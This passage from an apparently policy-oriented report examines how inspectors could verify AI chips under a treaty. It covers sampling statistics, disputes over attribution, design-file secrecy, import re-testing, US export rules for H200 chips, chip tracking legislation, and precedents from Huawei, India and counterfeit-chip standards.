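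Tolerating a few alarms doesn't work well either. If 100 chips in a lot of 10,000 are altered, and the test catches every altered chip in the sample, inspectors should expect about six alarms, half of them false. If they acted only on seven or more, they would wrongly flag a lot with no altered chips about 3 percent of the time, but they would catch the altered lot only a little over a third of the time.

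Following up each flagged chip with a different test is much better. The table's figures hold if each follow-up test also wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant chips, errors are independent and no test misses an altered chip. For the last column, inspectors initially believe there is a 10 percent chance that the lot contains 100 altered chips.

| Tests that flagged the chip | False alarms expected among 295 compliant chips | Chance of at least one | Chance that a flagged chip really is altered |
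|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.95 | 95% | 9% |
| Two | 0.03 | 2.9% | 91% |
| Three | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 99.9% |

The third test is worth having if there are many inspections. With 50 honest lots a year, the chance of wrongly confirming at least one chip that year would be 77 percent with two tests and 1.5 percent with three.

These figures depend on the tests failing for different reasons, so inspectors should follow a power measurement with a microscope examination rather than a second power measurement. Taking apart three flagged chips would cost about $90,000 in hardware, so inspectors could afford to do this routinely.

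Follow-up tests also miss some real violations. If two independent tests each catch 80 percent of altered chips, only 64 percent of those chips fail both. To keep a 95 percent chance of confirming at least one of the 100 altered chips, inspectors would need to increase the sample from about 370 chips to about 460.

### Cheating or malfunction

A confirmed alarm shows that a chip differs from its declared design, but not that anyone meant to cheat. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Inspections deter much less if a cheater can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly beforehand, so that both sides know the usual false alarms and their causes. The two sides would also agree on increasingly intrusive steps of disclosure and investigation, which must end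 with a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya considers the investigation itself partly a political question and doesn't work it out in the draft.

In 2003, the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared, in samples from the enrichment site at Natanz. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. In 2005, after analysing parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the particles. Laboratories could identify the uranium fairly quickly, but finding out where it came from took about two years and Pakistan's help. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if an inspected party blamed a foreign foundry for an extra circuit. To check the claim, they would need access to the foundry's masks and records.

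Inspectors also have to decide what happens to the chips while a disputed result is investigated. Baker and colleagues list three responses to hardware that turns out to be vulnerable: rely on other verification methods, stop using the hardware, or revoke its cryptographic keys. None of these requires proof of bad intent, so they also suit an ambiguous finding. The inspected party could, for instance, move the suspect lot out of its large clusters until the investigation is over.

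An inspecting party that wanted to slow down its rival could abuse such a rule by repeatedly finding reasons for doubt. If a lot of 10,000 chips costs $300 million and stays useful for four years, each idle month wastes about $6 million worth of hardware. It would help to set a time limit after which the chips go back into service unless the third laboratory has confirmed the alteration.

The inspected party may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, with a presumption that it conceals a more serious one. An ally may still be reluctant to pursue the violation. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections against violators with a great-power patron. They want anomalies in computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has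 to make an accusation. A confirmed laboratory finding could also automatically trigger the next step of an investigation.

The parties would have to agree on most of the rules for disputed results in advance, including what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, because once a dispute has begun, each side knows which rule would favour it.

### Design files that owners guard

A refusal may also have an honest motive. To compare a chip with its declared layout, a laboratory needs the layout, which could help a competitor copy the chip or an intelligence service find its weak points. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that this conflict is inherent in AI verification, because each added assurance may expose something strategically valuable, and limiting the exposure leaves more doubt.

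The article's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verification required some on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on AI chips could end up haggling in the same way over how many chips a laboratory may open and how much of each chip's layout it may see.

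How much a layout file reveals depends on the chip. Anyone who can buy a commercial chip can already have a laboratory take it apart, so the file mainly saves them time. For a chip that a government makes only for its own use, the inspection might be a rival's first chance to study its design.

One remedy is to keep the file at the designer's premises. The laboratory would bring its images there, run the comparison on an isolated computer and leave with only a list of mismatches. The inspecting party would worry that the designer had tampered with the computer, and the designer would worry that the inspectors' software was copying the file. Both worries would be reduced if the comparison ran on two computers, one trusted by each side, as Cankaya proposes for AI work. The laboratory would still need to see the layout around each mismatch to judge whether dust had caused it, so with hundreds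 of false alarms it would see a good deal of the design.

Alternatively, the designer could divide the layout into small squares and hand over a hash of each one. After the laboratory imaged the chip, the two sides would pick some squares at random, and the designer would reveal only those. The hashes prevent the designer from redrawing a square to match an altered chip. But revealing 5 percent of the squares gives only a 5 percent chance of exposing a change confined to a single square.

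The OPCW faces the same conflict in chemical plants. To protect trade secrets, some companies insist on a restricted mode of analysis in which chemists can't use the general libraries for identifying substances. The OPCW acknowledges in its leaflet that this may prevent them from fully identifying what a sample contains. A chip laboratory allowed to examine only the required security module would have the same problem.

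Baker and colleagues think that disclosing designs may do less harm than it first appears, because outside scrutiny could make the product more secure and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips. The theft argument won't reassure a designer whose files are still secret. They also mention technologies that would let inspectors check a design without reading it, but point out that these are only secure on hardware that the inspecting party has other reasons to trust.

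*War on the Rocks* proposes "filterability" as a requirement for the whole monitoring system, meaning that the system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a state. It also warns that a state has to consider what a rival with better AI may later infer from stored data. A laboratory's images of a chip would be especially revealing, because software that can't yet reconstruct the circuit from them may be able to in a few years.

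Deleting the images after a clean result would reduce this risk, but inspectors could then never re-examine them with better methods. They could instead leave the images with the inspected party and keep only a hash, which would let them detect any changes. But if the party later claimed to have lost the images, the inspectors would have no evidence left from a chip the laboratory had already destroyed.

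## Re-testing imported hardware

Most countries don't make AI chips, so they have to import them. An importing state can hold a shipment at the border and have its own laboratory test a sample, even if a foreign laboratory has already passed the shipment. Governments already test some imported and exported electronics for security reasons, and since January 2026 the United States has required laboratory tests of AI chips bound for China.

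### Why test a chip twice

The laboratory that tested a chip before export may not have checked what the importing government cares about. The exporting government may want to know that the chip isn't too fast for its destination. The importing government is unlikely to worry about that, but may want to know whether someone abroad can switch the chip off, which a speed test wouldn't reveal.

Someone may also have changed the shipment since the first test. A chip may pass through warehouses, freight companies and a server builder on its way to a data centre, and someone at any of these stages could load different firmware or substitute another chip. Nobody can rewire the silicon on the way, so a re-test for tampering in transit can concentrate on firmware, fuses, memory and each chip's identity.

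The importing state may also simply distrust the foreign laboratory, even if it is accredited.

A re-test can be more sensitive than the first test if the exporter hands over the original measurements. In the earlier example, a laboratory caught a 1 percent increase in power draw only 9 percent of the time because chips naturally differ from one another. Comparing each chip with its own earlier measurement cancels out those differences. If the difference between two measurements of an unchanged chip has a standard deviation of 0.2 percent, because of the instruments and the cooling, the laboratory can set its threshold at about 0.47 percent. It would then catch the same increase more than 99 percent of the time, with false alarms still at 1 percent. This only works for changes made after the first measurement, because a circuit that was in the chip from the start affects both measurements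 equally.

### From the hold to the release

Customs officers would first hold the shipment in a bonded warehouse, a secure store for goods that have not formally entered the country. They would check the seals and compare the serial numbers with the exporter's list.

The next step is to draw a random sample of chips. The importer can do this alone if only its own government has to believe the result. If the result might lead to a complaint under the treaty, the exporter should take part in the draw, send a witness to the laboratory and leave a second sealed set of chips in storage.

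The laboratory would then have each sampled chip sign a random number, and would read the chip's firmware and measure its speed, memory and links. It might also take a few chips apart. The measurements take hours, but imaging even one layer of a large AI chip could take years with a single microscope, so the importer can't hold every shipment until the images are ready. It could instead release the chips conditionally to a named data centre, whose owner would agree to take them out of service if the laboratory found a problem. A defence ministry that feared the chips contained an off switch would probably prefer to wait for the images.

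If the chips fail, the importer can reject the shipment, but it should keep the flagged chips, with their seals and records, and warn other members of the treaty. If it sent everything back, the exporter could destroy the evidence or sell the same chips to a less careful country.

### Testing everything, testing some or accepting the certificate

In January 2026, The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* gave a price of about $27,000 for an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. At that price, a shipment of 10,000 would cost about $270 million. Suppose the chips stay useful for four years, a non-destructive test takes one hour, and the importer has 20 test benches that run day and night.

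| | Test all 10,000 chips | Test 295 at random | Accept the foreign certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the test benches | 21 days | 15 hours | None |
| Value lost while the shipment waits | $3.9 million | $110,000 | None |
| Chance of catching 100 altered chips | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Chance of catching 10 altered chips | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Chance of catching one altered chip | 100% | 3% | 0% |

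*Chances for chips altered after the foreign test, if the importer's test never misses an altered chip it is given.*

Full re-testing makes sense only for quick tests that leave the chips intact. It would suit a small order for a military computer, where one altered chip might matter. None of the three options helps against a function that is in every chip and that the test can't detect. An importer that wants to look for such a function can take apart three chips from the shipment for $81,000, plus the cost of the microscope work.

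The importer could save more by testing only some shipments. If it picks one in five at random and tests 295 chips from each one it picks, it has a 19 percent chance of detecting tampering in a shipment that contains 100 altered chips. An exporter that put 100 altered chips in each of ten shipments would have about an 88 percent chance of being caught, but one that did so in a single shipment would probably succeed.

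Allies can reasonably accept each other's certificates if they share an interest in finding faults. Importers should still test a certified shipment occasionally, because a certificate covers only the chips the laboratory examined, in the condition they were in that day.

Some governments skip testing and exclude manufacturers they distrust. Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese firms: SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* explains that Congress was worried about hardware backdoors and malicious firmware, and that regulators proposed detailed rules in February 2026. Such a ban needs no laboratory and protects against hidden functions that nobody knows how to detect. But it also excludes harmless chips from those manufacturers, and it produces no evidence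 that a treaty body could use against the firms.

### The American test for chips bound for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, used to refuse licences to export advanced computing chips to China by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip is below two thresholds and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

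The first threshold is a "total processing performance" of 21,000. This measure is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 and performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the score stays the same. The second threshold is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200. The rule also names AMD's MI325X as an eligible chip. It scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, just below both limits.

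One condition is a laboratory test in the United States before export. The laboratory must review every shipment, but may do so by testing a representative sample that it chooses itself. It must confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed do not exceed the figures in the licence application.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States. A company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, can't control it. The laboratory also can't have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, or gain anything from the export except its fee. It needs the expertise to check the exporter's claims, but the rule doesn't require accreditation. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. Exporters who use that laboratory must then find another one before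 they can get case-by-case review again.

The exporter chooses the laboratory, pays it and sends its certificate to the bureau. An unscrupulous exporter could therefore look for a lenient laboratory, although this is risky because the bureau can disqualify laboratories. The bureau also says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications.

The rule sets no sample size, so a laboratory could argue that its sample was representative whether it tested three chips or 300 from a shipment of 10,000.

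The certificate also has to confirm an upper limit on performance, which a speed test can't establish on its own. For the H200 this is probably a minor problem, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States, so a laboratory can buy the domestic version and compare the two. The exporter also has to explain any changes to the specifications since the launch. A treaty inspector testing a new chip from a rival state would have neither advantage.

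All four measurements listed in the rule concern performance, and the rule doesn't require laboratories to look for hidden functions. Its security conditions apply to the buyer, who has to protect the building and screen remote users. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the tests as verifying "performance and security".

Another purpose of the trip to the laboratory is to let the US government charge a 25 percent import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* cites Reuters as reporting that they must enter the United States for the test before going to China. On 10,000 chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would be $67.5 million, more than eight times the value of the 295 chips in the example sample. The test requirement is therefore weak evidence that the government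 expects to find mislabelled chips.

The rule doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how many chips the laboratories have tested or whether any failed. Chips were exported, though. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter. In November 2026 the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

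The bureau issued another rule on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because someone might divert the chips. None of the four main changes the law firm lists concerns the laboratory test.

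### Tracking where a chip goes

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop chip smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final bill negotiated by the House and Senate. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

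The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. One option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" where the chip is supposed to be. Rehman, who has no legal training, counts about four options and reads the text as letting the department choose which one to use.

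These audits could provide good evidence against smuggling, but they check a chip's location, not its contents. Rehman also objects that the text doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so an owner who had lent chips out could bring them back in time.

The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement, and could require only techniques that are feasible at that point. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits.

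If the act required a tracking circuit or firmware, someone would have to test whether it works and resists tampering. The importing country might also test it to find out what other data it sends and to whom.

### China's questions about the H20

This had already happened with the H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. It pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as its legal basis.

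Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, arguing that a built-in off switch would help hackers.

Neither side published a laboratory test. Chinese laboratories didn't need Nvidia's permission to run one, because Chinese firms had already bought many H20s. The laboratories could have compared many chips, read the firmware and taken a few chips apart. Perhaps they did and found nothing, or found something and kept it secret. A negative result wouldn't have proved Nvidia's denial, and Nvidia couldn't prove it with documents either. The regulator could discourage purchases without showing that anything was wrong with the chip.

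China has also restricted imports of the newer H200, though it has an economic motive, since it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* (Jacobs, January 2026) cited reports that Chinese customs had delayed or refused clearance for H200 shipments. By August, limited numbers were entering the country under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But in November, Financial Express cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

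At $27,000 each, these chips would be worth $16.2 billion, and over a useful life of four years they would lose about $340 million of that value every month. A treaty that allowed importers to hold chips would therefore have to specify which test would end a hold and set a deadline, or any state could use the hold to protect its own chip industry.

### Britain's centre for Huawei equipment

Britain tried a more thorough approach with the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied much of the country's telecommunications equipment. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to examine its products used in British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, but the staff were security-cleared. An oversight board reported each year on how much assurance this work could provide. From 2016, the board was chaired by the head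 of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The centre had access to the supplier's source code, which treaty inspectors might never get. But it also had to show that British networks were running this code. The usual method is to compile the source code independently and compare the result with the software on the equipment. Huawei's software build process was so complicated that the centre could not do this reliably. In 2018 the board warned that the centre could not be sure it was examining the right code. An inspector who reruns chip design tools on a declared text and gets a different layout would have the same problem.

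The board's earlier reports had been reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. Its 2019 report was more critical. The centre had found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software of one mobile base station product. Some were old versions with known vulnerabilities, and an engineer who fixes one copy can easily overlook the others.

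The National Cyber Security Centre attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. They were still a security risk, because an attacker can exploit a mistake as easily as a deliberate backdoor. A government that wanted a backdoor could also ask for one that looked like a mistake.

In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and the National Cyber Security Centre judged that replacement chips would make the equipment much harder to vouch for. Ten years of studying Huawei's products were of limited help once the company had to change its components. AI chips also change, with a new generation every year or two.

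### India's tests for cameras

Under India's compulsory registration order, manufacturers may not sell certain electronic goods until a recognised laboratory has tested them. India added security requirements to the order in 2024, and since April 2025 these have applied to new models of internet-connected surveillance cameras, whether made in India or abroad. The government worried that foreign states could use the cameras for spying.

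Manufacturers have to submit the hardware, software and source code, and disclose where the main components, including the central chip, come from. Laboratories check, for example, that debugging ports are disabled or protected, and that each camera has its own cryptographic keys and accepts only signed firmware. They also try to break into the cameras over the network.

The scheme quickly ran into delays. Reuters reported in May 2025 that 342 applications were pending and that testing was complete for only 35 of them, just one of which came from a foreign company. The government's 15 laboratories could review 28 applications at a time. Manufacturers complained about lost sales and having to hand over source code. AI chips have billions of transistors and are far more complex than cameras, so testing them without similar delays would require far more laboratories or a much narrower test.

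India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre runs a similar scheme for telecommunications equipment. Both schemes use type approval, in which a laboratory tests a few units of a model and the approval then covers every unit of that model. This can catch a weakness in the design, but it won't catch a batch with different firmware that arrives six months later unless someone also tests units picked at random from shipments or shops.

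### Routine tests for counterfeit chips

Searching for counterfeits is the commercial practice closest to drawing chips from a lot and destroying some. Counterfeiters often take old chips from scrapped circuit boards, sand off the markings and print new ones. Standard AS6171, first published in 2016 by the engineering body SAE International, describes how laboratories should look for such parts. The tests depend on the risk, so laboratories examine a part for an aircraft more thoroughly than one for a toy.

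The laboratory first examines the parts under a microscope for scratches and fresh paint. It can X-ray a part to see whether the die and its wires look right, measure which metals are in the connections, and run electrical tests. It then opens a few parts to read the maker's marks on the die. The most thorough method is "design recovery", in which the laboratory removes the die's layers and reconstructs the circuit.

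In the United States, the legal basis is mostly procurement law. Congress passed a law at the end of 2011 that led to rules requiring major defence contractors to detect and avoid counterfeit parts. Contracts can specify which standard to use.

For larger lots, the 2012 edition of AS6081, a related standard for distributors, calls for visually inspecting 122 sampled parts in detail, X-raying 45 and opening three. The chance of drawing at least one counterfeit from a lot of 10,000 depends on how many counterfeits the lot contains.

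| Share of counterfeits in the lot | Among 122 parts inspected visually | Among 45 parts X-rayed | Among 3 parts opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 36% | 3% |
| 10% | Practically 100% | 99% | 27% |
| 50% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 88% |

These samples are adequate for catching a dealer who fills a large part of a lot with fakes, but weak against a state that alters one chip in a hundred and leaves no trace on the outside of the package.

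The tests do find ordinary counterfeits. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, reported on 16 military-grade parts it had bought from online vendors. Vendors supplied four of them in response to orders for part numbers that no manufacturer had ever used. A laboratory tested the other 12 and concluded that all were probably counterfeit.

Laboratories that look for counterfeits can usually ask the original manufacturer for a genuine part or a description of one. The manufacturer is willing to help because counterfeiters damage its business. Under a treaty, however, the manufacturer may itself be the suspect.

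### What a treaty could borrow

The schemes differ in what their tests cover, so they would catch different kinds of cheating.

| Scheme | What the testers examine | A few altered chips in a shipment | A function hidden in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule | Performance of a sample from each shipment | Only if the sample is large enough and the change affects performance | No |
| Audits under the Chip Security Act | Location of the chips | No, unless chips are missing | No |
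| British centre for Huawei | Source code and equipment | Unlikely | Perhaps, if it is in the software |
| Indian camera tests | A few examples of each model | No | Perhaps, if it is in the firmware |
| Counterfeit tests | A sample from each lot | Unlikely | Only with design recovery and a trustworthy reference |

The US rule makes it easier to argue that a treaty could require laboratory tests of AI chips, since a government has already made such tests a condition of trade and the trade went ahead. A treaty could use the rule's definition of processing performance unchanged, but the rule doesn't specify a sample size.

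A treaty would need both a random sample large enough to find a selective change and a close comparison of some chips with their declared design. None of these schemes combines the two, and none has been publicly shown to find a hidden function in the silicon of an AI chip.

Importing governments also face a lower standard of proof than treaty inspectors. A government that controls its own market can refuse a product because its laboratory has doubts, and Britain removed Huawei's equipment without showing that it contained a backdoor. Treaty inspectors would have to convince other governments, some of which would be reluctant to believe them. An importer that wanted to use its findings in a treaty dispute would have to draw samples, keep custody of them and record tests to the treaty's standard from the start, because it couldn't correct a badly drawn sample after the laboratory had found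 something.

An importer's tests could still help the inspectors. If ten countries bought chips from the same production lot and each tested 30 at random, they would together test 300. If 1 percent of the lot was altered and the altered chips were spread evenly among the buyers, the ten countries would have about a 95 percent chance of testing at least one altered chip, compared with about 26 percent for each country alone. They would have to share serial numbers and measurements, use the same test, and warn each other about suspicious results. An exporter could avoid detection by sending all the altered chips to one friendly buyer that doesn't test them.

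These tests would miss chips that never cross a border. A state that designs, manufactures and uses its own chips has no foreign importer to check them, so inspectors would need access to its factories and data centres.
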